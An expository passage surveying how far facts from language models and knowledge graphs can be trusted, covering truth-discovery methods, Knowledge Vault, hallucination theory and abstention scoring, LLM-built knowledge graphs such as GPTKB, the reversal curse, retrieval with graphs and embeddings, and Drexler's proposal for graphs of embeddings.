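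Nobody knows the accuracies in advance, so the program starts with a guess, such as 0.8 for every source. It calculates the probability of each value, sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it states, and repeats the two steps until the numbers barely change. This method can fail if most sources share an error, because the program then lowers its accuracy estimate for the sources that are right. The formula also assumes that all false answers are equally likely, although some mistakes are more common than others. It assumes that only one answer is true as well, which is wrong for a question about somebody's children, since a person can have several.

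In 2012 Xian Li and colleagues tested methods for resolving conflicts between sources, using stock prices and flight times from dozens of websites. Choosing the most common value was right for about 91% of the stock data and 86% of the flight data. Accounting for websites that copied from each other raised the flight figure to about 94%.

### Knowledge Vault and Knowledge-Based Trust

Google researchers applied similar ideas to the whole web. Their Knowledge Vault, which Dong and colleagues described in 2014, extracted triples from text, tables, page layouts and publishers' markup. A classifier estimated the probability that each triple was true from the number of pages that contained it and the confidence scores from the extraction programs.

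The system also estimated how plausible a triple was from the facts already in Freebase, a graph that Google owned. For example, from indirect evidence on the web, it gave a probability of only 0.14 that the hockey player Barry Richter had studied at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The fact that he came from Madison, which was in Freebase, raised the probability to 0.61. This method helps on average, but it gives unusual facts lower probabilities than typical ones, even when their sources are equally good.

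Knowledge Vault gave 271 million of its 1.6 billion candidate triples a probability above 0.9, and about a third of those were not in Freebase. To train and test the system, the researchers treated a triple as false if Freebase had a different value for the same subject and relation, so gaps and errors in Freebase affected the results.

A wrong triple might come from a page with a false statement or from a program that misread a true one. Knowledge-Based Trust, which Dong and colleagues published in 2015, estimated the two kinds of error separately, so that a site wouldn't lose trust when Google's software misread it. From 2.8 billion extracted triples, it estimated the accuracy of 119 million web pages. The researchers checked 100 sites with high scores and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a high PageRank, Google's link-based measure of importance. Of 15 popular gossip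 sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. Links, which Doctorow had preferred to publishers' descriptions, measured popularity more than accuracy.

Google said in 2015 that it had no specific plans to use Knowledge-Based Trust in its products. When it closed Freebase and offered the data to Wikidata, many of the facts lacked the references that Wikidata requires. Researchers used Knowledge Vault to suggest web pages as sources, and volunteers then had to approve the statements one at a time. Google also tried publishers' own metadata again, and from 2017 its search results showed verdicts that fact-checkers had marked up with schema.org's vocabulary. It began to phase out the feature in 2025.

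### When sources agree on an error

In February 2009, just before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous editor added "Wilhelm" to his long list of first names in the German Wikipedia. Several newspapers and news sites copied the false name. When Wikipedia's editors questioned the name, one of those reports served as the source for keeping it.

Agreement between sources is evidence only to the extent that they could have disagreed. If four newspapers with accuracies of 0.9 had checked the name independently, their combined score would have been 18, with n at 10. But they all copied one anonymous edit, so the score should have been that of the edit alone, or 2.71 if its accuracy was 0.6. The same calculation applies whether a system stores the newspapers' claims as triples, as text or in the weights of a network. Even independent sources can share a mistake,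 as astronomers' reference books did when they greatly overestimated Pluto's mass for decades.

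## How far facts stated by a language model can be trusted

If a business register and a company's website give different headcounts for the company, Wikidata can store both figures, each with a reference. A language model usually gives one figure and no source, in the same tone whether the figure appeared often in its training text or not at all. Anyone who wants to rely on the answer has to find out separately how likely it is to be true, whether the model would give it again, and where it came from.

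### Why models state falsehoods

The computer scientist Adam Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, when his birthday was and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace such errors to how models learn from text and how people test them.

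A language model can spell words it has seldom seen because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if the training text lacks someone's birthday, the model has no basis for choosing the true date over the other 364. It tends to give a date anyway, because a date usually follows "was born on".

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on these errors. Let s be the share of statements in the training text whose fact appears there only once. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least

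s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training statements, m is the number of wrong answers to each question, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. Suppose the text has a billion statements of birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The bound is then about 19%, minus δ. Training normally keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

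The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of a naturalist's 1,000 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. A model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once in its training text, in which case its errors are about people whose birthdays never appear there.

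A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would have a large δ, because people who write about birthdays usually state them. The bound therefore applies to models that have only been trained to predict text. Later training can teach them to abstain, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that false answers are not inevitable.

### The scoring rule

The second cause is that most tests give no credit for answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. On those nine, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

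They propose that every question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Answering at 80% confidence then gains 0.2 points on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 3), while answering at 70% loses 0.2 (0.7 − 0.3 × 3). A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9.

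Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed how ordinary scoring discourages a simple remedy. They had four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice each, and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The percentages below follow from the published scores:

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, asked twice | Wrong, asked twice |
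|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

Asking twice removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, asking twice improved the score at every penalty tested, including zero. The models still guessed too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when asked only once, so they would have done better by never answering.

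### Objections to this account

The explanation works best for obscure facts without a pattern and less well for invented references to books and articles. Authors list their publications in many places, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, but models have often invented titles. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

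The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as correct when it repeats a Wikipedia hoax and as wrong when it states a truth that Wikipedia lacks. Real training text contains many mistakes, so the bound probably understates how often a model is wrong.

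Developers share responsibility with the tests for models' false answers, since companies don't have to train their models by the rules of public benchmarks. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for "I don't know" during training directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. Teaching a model to follow any confidence threshold the user sets is harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in which the model failed to learn different behaviour for different thresholds, and proposes a new training method to fix this.

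The most serious objection is that a model can't abstain from its wrong answers unless it can identify them. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its later training and less so afterwards. But *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) stresses that even a calibrated model may be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

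The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones has its own measure, called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues simulated a calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and abstains when its confidence is low:

| AUROC | Right answers lost in cutting errors to 5% |
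|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% |

Published results on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend that models express doubt instead of staying silent. For example, a model should write "probably 1912" if it would often give a different year when asked again. This works for a human reader, but a program that saves the answer as a triple has to save the "probably" too, or the guess will be recorded as a fact.

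### Current results when models may abstain

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall across fields such as law, health and software. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and loses nothing for declining. Total scores run from −100 to 100. In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

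Carbon and Fable 5.1 reached similar scores in very different ways. The shares of right and wrong answers below follow from the published figures. The last three columns show what the same answers would score under other penalties:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.5% | 4.5% | 58.5 | 54 | 45 |

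Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than any other model tested, but about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. Fable 5.1 is the better source for someone who will check every answer, but Carbon is much better for copying answers straight into a database.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among a model's wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. The figure means little alone, because a model can get a low rate by declining almost every question. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

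Progress has been fast. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that only five models scored above zero in an earlier round. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 13; it was right 54% of the time and wrong about 40%. The top score later rose to 33 and then 44. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

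Yona and colleagues argued in May 2026 that models had become more reliable mostly by learning more facts, and much less by identifying questions they can't answer correctly. Results for the two Gemini models are evidence that this is changing, because right answers rose by less than five percentage points from one to the other, while wrong answers fell from about 40% to 4.5%. The results don't show how many right answers Carbon withheld, so the drawback that Yona and colleagues warn about may remain.

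### Turning a model's answers into a knowledge graph

A benchmark can reveal only the errors its makers thought to test for. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, instead had a model write out as much as possible of what it had learned, as triples. Their graph is called GPTKB. They began with a single name, Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined something like hypertext in 1945. The procedure then repeats these steps:

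1. Ask the model for triples about the name.
2. Have the model decide which objects in those triples are names of particular things.
3. Ask about each new name in the same way.

The first triples about Bush led to MIT, and the second round led to Alan Turing. After ten rounds, 27 hours and $3,500, GPT-4o mini had produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million things. Later versions used stronger models:

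| Version | Source model | Triples | Entities | Sampled triples judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2024) | GPT-4o mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 31% |
| 1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 75% |
| 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 94.5% |

The accuracy figures come from different checks, so comparing them overstates the improvement. For the first version, another language model compared each triple with snippets from a web search. It found support for 31% and contradictions for only 7%, and called 61% plausible. The 75% figure comes from *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025). For version 2.0, people checked 200 triples. But stronger models do state true facts more often. When the 2024 team applied the same check to similar-sized samples from three models, it confirmed 38% of GPT-4o mini's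 triples, 69% of Llama 3.1 70B's and 78% of GPT-4o's.

### Old defects in the new graph

The first GPTKB used names as identifiers, so it had separate entries for "The Elbe River", "River Elbe", "Elbe River", "river Elbe" and "Elbe". Three of them gave the river's length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. The model also used 788,000 different names for relations, including both "instanceOf" and "isA" for the same relation.

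*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) fixed much of this in version 2.0. It gives each thing an identifier and a description, as Wikidata does, and has a model link each new name to an existing entry or create one. For example, the model can use the triple (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich) to distinguish Munich the film from the existing entry for the city.

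The method keeps 309 entries called "Faculty of Law" separate. In a sample, 98% of mergers between identical names and 91% of mergers between different names were correct. The older method listed 365 eurozone members and the new one listed 30, but the real number is 21. Some of the extra entries exist because the graph has separate entries for countries and their governments.

Performance may be lower in other settings. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) lets users build such graphs on any topic, often with smaller models. In the paper's tests, 78% of sampled mergers were correct. One wrong merger joined "Sonnengott", German for "sun god", to the Babylonian god Shamash.

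Writing knowledge as triples causes other defects. A triple has no place for a third participant, so GPT-5.1 made up a relation for a single city in (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km). Version 2.0 also gives no source for any triple, and its facts are fixed as of GPT-5.1's training.

A language model can write a paragraph about the Elbe that leaves open whether "Elbe" and "River Elbe" are the same thing. The duplicates appeared when somebody wanted a list that a program could count and query. This is good evidence that ontologies need identifiers and agreed relations, even when a model replaces the editors. The two lengths given for the Elbe are a different problem, because there the model's own answers were inconsistent.

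### Consistency across wordings and directions

A language model can give different answers to the same question, whereas a reasoner gives the same answer each time it runs the same query on the same graph. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 of the runs gave about 21 triples each and 32 gave about 38. Within the first group, two runs shared about two-thirds of their triples on average, counting only exact matches. Some of the differences were only in wording.

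Rewording the question adds more variation. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues asked early language models for the same facts in different words, and a large BERT model gave matching answers for only about 60% of the pairs of phrasings. Current models are far better at understanding a reworded question, but their output still varies with the language of the prompt. In Giordano and colleagues' tests, Gemma 4 produced 63,900 facts about San Francisco when prompted in Spanish and 51,200 when prompted in English.

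Agreement between a model's answers is useful but limited evidence that they are true. Asking GPT-5 the same question twice caught most of its errors because its guesses varied. The model repeated the remaining errors, and asking it a tenth time would provide no independent evidence about them.

Models can also fail when a question reverses a fact, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the "reversal curse" in 2023. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. The researchers also trained models on invented facts stated in one direction, and the models did no better than chance when tested in the other. If the fact was in the prompt, the models could reverse it easily.

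The cause is the training objective. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains a model to predict her name after his, but not his name after hers. With a single triple (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer), a query can find either name from the other, because it can leave either end blank.

Swapping the terms in a true sentence can make it false, as when "every dog is an animal" becomes "every animal is a dog". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by the proper inverse of each relation, such as "child of" for "parent of". A model that swaps the two names but keeps the same relation makes a different mistake from the one being tested.

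Developers can reduce the reversal curse by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and training the model to fill them in, so that it learns to predict each name. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this works, so the curse is a limit of one training method. They also found that the models seem to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as a single fact they can use in both directions.

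GPTKB seems to show the same failure on a large scale. Of the 318,000 triples about spouses in its first version, only 8,000 had a matching triple in the other direction. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model listed only about 35 triples for each entity, so it may have left out marriages it could have named if asked. An ontology would supply the missing triples with one rule that marriage is symmetric, but the rule would also add triples for any marriages the model had invented.

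### Tracing an answer to the training text

A language model has nowhere to attach a reference, because each training step adds a small adjustment to the same weights:

W = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + …

A model's final weights combine all its training updates into a sum, and the individual updates can't be recovered from that sum alone. A model can learn that a figure comes from a business register if the training text mentions the register. But it can also attach the wrong source to a figure, because it predicts the source as it predicts any other text.

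Someone with access to a model's training text can partly trace an answer to its sources, most simply by searching the text for phrases from the answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this within seconds for the institute's open models, whose training text is public. A match shows that the words were in the training text, but the model might have given the same answer without the matching document.

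A second method estimates how the answer would change if a document had counted for more in training. For an answer q and a training document z, the estimated influence is

∇ℓ(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

∇ℓ lists how the loss on a text changes with each weight, and H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. A large positive value means that counting z more heavily in training would have made q more probable. H has far too many entries to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

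In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how much individual training documents influenced the output of models with up to 52 billion parameters. A document's influence fell to almost nothing if it mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order from the prompt and response, which fits the reversal curse. In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google searched 160 billion tokens of training text for the passages that led a model to state particular facts. Their influence method was better than keyword search at finding passages that changed the model's answer, but worse at finding passages that stated the fact. The passages that influenced an answer may therefore not be ones a reader could cite to support it.

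Outsiders can't use either method on most leading commercial models, because the developers don't publish the training text.

### Citations when a model searches

A model that searches the web can link to pages so that readers can check its answer, but they still have to judge whether a page supports the claim. Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

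Three studies from 2023 to 2025 found many unsupported claims:

| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023 | four AI search engines | 74.5% of citations supported their sentence; citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences |
| Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o with web search, on medical questions | sources did not support about 30% of statements |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025 | four assistants, on news questions | 31% of answers had serious problems with sources |

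The models in these studies are old, so the figures probably overstate the error rate of current models. The figures also measure different things. A sentence can fail because it has no citation, and the broadcasters counted both missing and misleading attributions.

By comparison, about 92% of the Wikidata references that Amaral and colleagues checked supported their statements. A Wikidata statement makes one small claim, while a sentence in a search engine's answer may make several that its citations must support. A search engine also writes a new answer to each question, so each answer needs its own check.

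## Systems that combine ontologies with language models

Developers have tried to combine an ontology's checkable statements with a language model's ability to handle ordinary text. They have used models to write ontologies, had models answer from knowledge graphs, stored an assistant's memories in a graph with dates, and attached vectors to graphs that people built.

### Ontologies written by language models

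The makers of GPTKB turned a model's own answers into triples, but many developers want a graph of what a set of documents states. In 2024 Bowen Zhang and Harold Soh published a method that can start without a schema:

1. A language model reads a passage and writes triples in any words that fit, such as (Lee, lectures at, Oxford).
2. The model writes a short definition of each relation it has used.
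3. A program embeds the definitions and looks for similar ones already in the schema. If the model judges that one has the same meaning, the program uses the existing relation. Otherwise it adds the new one.

The model defines each phrase after reading the passage it appears in, so the program can separate two meanings of "runs". Phrases such as "works for" and "is employed by" get nearly the same definition, so the program can merge them, whereas open information extraction would leave them unrelated.

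People using this method don't have to list the relations in advance, but they still have to decide how finely to divide them. For example, whether "lectures at" should count as "is employed by" depends on whether the graph's users need to distinguish visiting lecturers from employees. The method also adds sources of error. The model can extract a false statement from a correct document, and the schema can depend on the order of the documents, because the first wording found for a relation becomes the standard one.

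A more cautious approach starts from a human-made ontology. Nirenburg, Krishnaswamy and McShane (2023), in *Hybrid Machine Learning/Knowledge Base Systems Learning through Natural Language Dialogue*, began with about 160,000 triples and 30,000 English word senses. In their main example, the program reads that systemic sclerosis is an autoimmune disease of unknown origin that affects connective tissue. Its vocabulary lacks the words "systemic" and "sclerosis", but it has a class for autoimmune diseases, so it creates a subclass that inherits everything the ontology states about them. The planned next step is to prompt a language model about each property of the new class and interpret the answers in the same way. Nirenburg and colleagues warn that the model's text may be incomplete or false, and they tested only a small part of the plan, using words for simple objects such as blocks and balls.

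In 2025, Anna Sofia Lippolis and colleagues tested how well language models write ontologies. The models had to write the classes and relations for ten ontologies from their requirements, which included 100 questions that the finished ontologies should be able to answer. With the better of two prompting methods, OpenAI's o1-preview did significantly better than novice ontology engineers. But novices are a lower standard than experts, and the quality of the results varied. Current models are much stronger than o1-preview.

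Also in 2025, Jiaxin Bai and colleagues had models build graphs with more than 900 million nodes from about 50 million documents. They reported more than 90% agreement between the categories their system produced and human-made ones. They measured agreement by the similarity of the categories' wording, so the score shows that the model chose sensible names but would not reveal an error like Wikidata's use of "gene" for two different things.

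### Answering from a knowledge graph

In plain text retrieval, a program cuts documents into passages and gives each one an embedding. It then adds to the prompt the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This can fail when the answer depends on two passages. If someone asks where a company's chief executive was born, the passage that gives the birthplace may not mention the company, so its embedding may be far from the question's. With a graph, a program can follow one link from the company to its chief executive and another to the birthplace, and give the model both triples.

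In 2024 Darren Edge and colleagues at Microsoft published GraphRAG, which also handles questions about a whole collection, such as the main themes of a series of podcasts. A language model extracts a graph from the text, and a program divides the graph into clusters of closely linked things. The model then summarises each cluster and uses the summaries to answer questions. On podcast transcripts, a language model acting as judge found these answers more comprehensive than those from plain retrieval in 72% to 83% of comparisons.

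Later comparisons were less favourable to graphs. Haoyu Han and colleagues tested plain retrieval and graph-based retrieval under the same conditions in 2025. Plain retrieval was better on questions that needed one fact or a detail, and graphs were better on questions that combined several facts. The graphs contained only about two-thirds of the correct answers because the extraction step had missed the rest. Han and colleagues also found that a language model's preference between two answers could change when they swapped the order of the answers. Qiming Zeng and colleagues corrected for biases of this kind in another 2025 evaluation and found much smaller gains from graphs than earlier papers had reported.

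These graphs came from the same text that plain retrieval searched, so they could add structure but no facts. The case for graphs is stronger when people have already agreed on a schema. In 2023 Juan Sequeda and colleagues gave GPT-4 questions about an insurance company's data. It answered 16% correctly when it wrote queries for the ordinary database, and 54% when it wrote them for a knowledge graph of the same data and could read the ontology.

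In a follow-up, a program checked each query against the ontology before running it. If a query treated a policy as a person, for example, the program could return the broken rule to the model and request a new query. This raised accuracy to 72%, and in another 8% of cases the system returned "I don't know". Sequeda's employer sold knowledge graph software. GPT-4 is also old now, so the gap may be smaller today. Still, the check doesn't depend on which model wrote the query. It can't detect a query that obeys every rule but answers a different question.

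### A dated graph as an agent's memory

An assistant that works with somebody for months needs to remember what the person has told it, including facts that later change. Preston Rasmussen and colleagues at the company Zep described a graph for this purpose in January 2025. After each message, the system takes these steps:

1. A language model extracts the people, things and facts in the message.
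2. The system searches for existing nodes with similar names, and the model decides whether any of them is the same thing.
3. The model works out when each fact began or ended, using the date of the message to interpret phrases such as "two weeks ago".
4. The system finds stored facts similar to the new one, and the model decides whether they contradict it. If one does, the system ends the old fact when the new one begins.

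Suppose a user mentions in March that she works at a bakery, and on 9 June that she started at a hotel on 1 June. The graph then contains both facts:

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works at the bakery | unknown | 1 June | 3 March | 9 June |
| works at the hotel | 1 June | | 9 June | |

The first pair of dates gives valid time and the second gives recording time, so the assistant can answer both where she worked in April and what its records showed on 5 June. No editor has to enter the dates, but the model now has to judge whether a new fact replaces an old one, as an editor would have done. If she kept her job at the bakery and works at the hotel on weekends, the system has wrongly recorded the bakery job as ended.

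In Zep's own test, GPT-4o answered 71.2% of questions about long chat histories correctly with the graph, compared with 60.2% when it read the whole history. But on questions about what the assistant had written, using the graph lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 80.4%.

Tests by Zep's competitors were less favourable. In 2025, Prateek Chhikara and colleagues at Mem0 tested it on a different set of conversations. Zep scored about 66%, while putting the whole conversation in the prompt scored about 73%. Zep objected that Mem0 had set up Zep's software wrongly, and published a score of about 75%. Mem0's comparison of its own two systems is more informative about graphs. Adding a graph to its ordinary memory raised the overall score from 66.9% to 68.4%, and the score on questions about time from 55.5% to 58.1%.

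Yuanzhe Hu, Yu Wang and Julian McAuley tested whether memory systems can replace old facts with new ones. They gave the systems long lists of facts in which later entries overrode earlier ones, then asked questions that combined several facts. Every system scored below 10%, including those that built graphs. A graph with correct end dates for its facts would make such questions easy, so the systems probably struggle to enter the facts correctly and retrieve them. These tests all used models from 2025 or earlier.

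### The Wikidata Embedding Project

People who search Wikidata often don't know the label of the item they want. On 1 October 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland launched a database of vectors for Wikidata's items, which it announced in *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025). The project leaves the triples unchanged and adds another way to find them.

The embedding model takes text, so a program must first turn each item into text. According to Wikidata's *Vector Database* page, the text for the writer Douglas Adams begins with his name, description and other names, followed by lines such as "place of birth: Cambridge". The program includes qualifiers, so the line for his work as a novelist has its start date. It leaves out identifiers from other databases because their digits have no pattern that an embedding model could use. If the text is too long, the program splits it and repeats the name and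 description in each part. Each part becomes a vector of 512 numbers.

A search compares the query's vector with these vectors and also runs an ordinary keyword search. To merge the two lists, the program gives each item the score

Σ 1/(60 + r),

where r is the item's rank in a list and the sum runs over the lists that contain it. An item that comes third in both lists scores 0.0317, slightly more than one that comes first in one list and tenth in the other (0.0307). This favours items that match both the meaning and the words of the query.

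In Stack Overflow's *Even GenAI uses Wikipedia as a source* (2026), project lead Philippe Saadé explained that the vectors cover only the items with a Wikipedia article, about 30 million of Wikidata's 119 million, and come from a copy of the data made in September 2024. The launch announcement called the project "always up to date", which is true only of Wikidata itself. A program can use an old vector to find the item for Douglas Adams and then fetch the item's current statements from Wikidata, but it can't use the vectors to find an item created in 2025.

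Saadé recommends vector search for exploring and Wikidata's query language, SPARQL, for exact answers. He says language models rarely write correct SPARQL for Wikidata because they have to know the right identifiers and how items are linked. Saadé (2025) describes a server that lets a model look up both before it writes a query, so that it invents fewer identifiers. *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs* (2026) describes a record-matching system that also combines vector search with graph data, first searching the Wikidata vectors and then fetching the triples around the items it finds.

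### How many sets of results a vector search can return

Suppose four people, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev, each have a vector with two numbers and a length of 1. The vectors are points on a circle, in that order. A query is another point on the circle, and the search returns the two nearest people. Those two are always neighbours, so no query can return Ann and Cara. Only four of the six possible pairs can be results. If only Ann and Cara like quokkas, no vector for "Who likes quokkas?" gives the right answer. Moving the points can make Ann and Cara neighbours, but it separates another pair. With a third number in each vector, the points can spread over a sphere, and all six pairs become possible.

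Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general limit of this kind. Suppose there are n documents, and that for every set of k documents some query must return exactly that set. Each right document must also score at least 2γ higher than each wrong one, so that small errors don't change the result. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

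d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k documents. The proof shows that queries for different sets must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them therefore don't overlap, and a space with d dimensions has room for only so many. With γ at 0.1, the minimum dimensions are:

| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
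| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

Large search engines mostly use vectors with fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest used in research have about 4,096. Searches that use vectors of these sizes therefore cannot return some sets of 1,000 results.

The theorem covers systems that use one vector per document and must return every possible set without a mistake. It doesn't identify which sets will fail, and real users need only a tiny fraction of them. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, explain why short vectors work so well in practice. If any positive margin is enough, 2k + 1 dimensions suffice to return every set of k documents, however many documents there are, so five are enough for every pair. That margin may be far too small to use, but even the largest possible margin needs only on the order of k · log(n/k) dimensions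 for n documents, which grows slowly with n.

### Why embedding models fail sooner than the theorem requires

To test real models, Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like, and 1,000 questions, such as "Who likes apples?", each with two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right people into their top 100 results. Keyword search was nearly perfect, but in a smaller version of the test its score fell by almost 90% when synonyms replaced the original words. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it could read the 46 relevant descriptions.

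The theorem can't explain most of this failure. When the researchers adjusted the vectors directly instead of computing them from text, 12 dimensions were enough for those 46 people, and the models' vectors had at least 1,024.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in 20 datasets. They kept each model's document vectors and searched mathematically for the best possible vector for each query. On nearly every dataset, these vectors could retrieve more than 95% of the right documents. The vectors that the models computed for new queries mostly retrieved less than half, and often less than a quarter. So in most cases a good query vector existed, but the model had not learned to produce it. Further training helped little. On the test about people's likes, one model learned the training questions perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right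 answers to new ones.

*The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about product search. It attributes 40.2% of 500 failed searches, examined by hand, to vectors with too few dimensions. The vectors tested had at most 384 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions may matter more in that study. But a manual diagnosis is weaker evidence than finding a query vector that retrieves the right results.

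Giving each document several vectors, usually one per token, avoids much of the problem. In Wikum and colleagues' test, a model of this kind found 99.8% of the right people for new questions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that for some tasks a single vector per text would need exponentially many dimensions, while several vectors per text would not. Using several vectors takes more storage and makes searches slower.

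A similar limit applies when vectors replace part of an ontology. *Compact Geometric Representations of Hierarchies* (2026) derives a minimum number of dimensions that vectors need to represent which items in a hierarchy lie below which others. A knowledge graph has no such limit because it stores the links themselves. If Ann and Cara are the only people it records as liking quokkas, a query for people who like quokkas returns exactly those two. But someone has to record those facts first, and the query has to use the right relation.

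### Drexler's proposal for graphs of embeddings

All these systems still store facts as words or triples. In *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes storing them as graphs whose nodes are embeddings instead of words. He calls these graphs quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs. Machines would translate text into QNRs and add them to a shared store that other machines could use.

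Drexler argues that QNRs, which are graphs of vectors, can express everything that language can, and more. A vector can stand for any word, but also for things that words describe poorly, such as a particular face. A graph can represent the grammar of any sentence, but also structures that no sentence has. QNRs also suit training better than language does. In his full report, *QNRs* (2021), Drexler criticises the vocabularies of natural languages as "nondifferentiable", which means that training can't change a word slightly to reduce an error, the way it can adjust a vector.

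The argument is sound as a claim about what QNRs can express. The node for "evidence" in a court report could lie between two of WordNet's senses, so nobody would have to choose between them. But a notation that allows finer distinctions is useful only if its readers interpret them in the same way. Drexler accepts that it takes a longer argument to show that QNRs would work much better than language in practice.

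New knowledge would enter the store as new nodes and links, without retraining a model. Drexler suggests combining overlapping reports with a looser form of unification, the step in logic that makes two expressions identical by filling in their blanks. If one report gives an earthquake's place and time and another gives its place and strength, a program could merge them when the places have similar enough embeddings. This again raises the problem of choosing how similar two things must be to count as the same. In a later post, *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Drexler argues that separate, interpretable entries could be corrected much like a list of statements, and that every system using the store would then get the correction.

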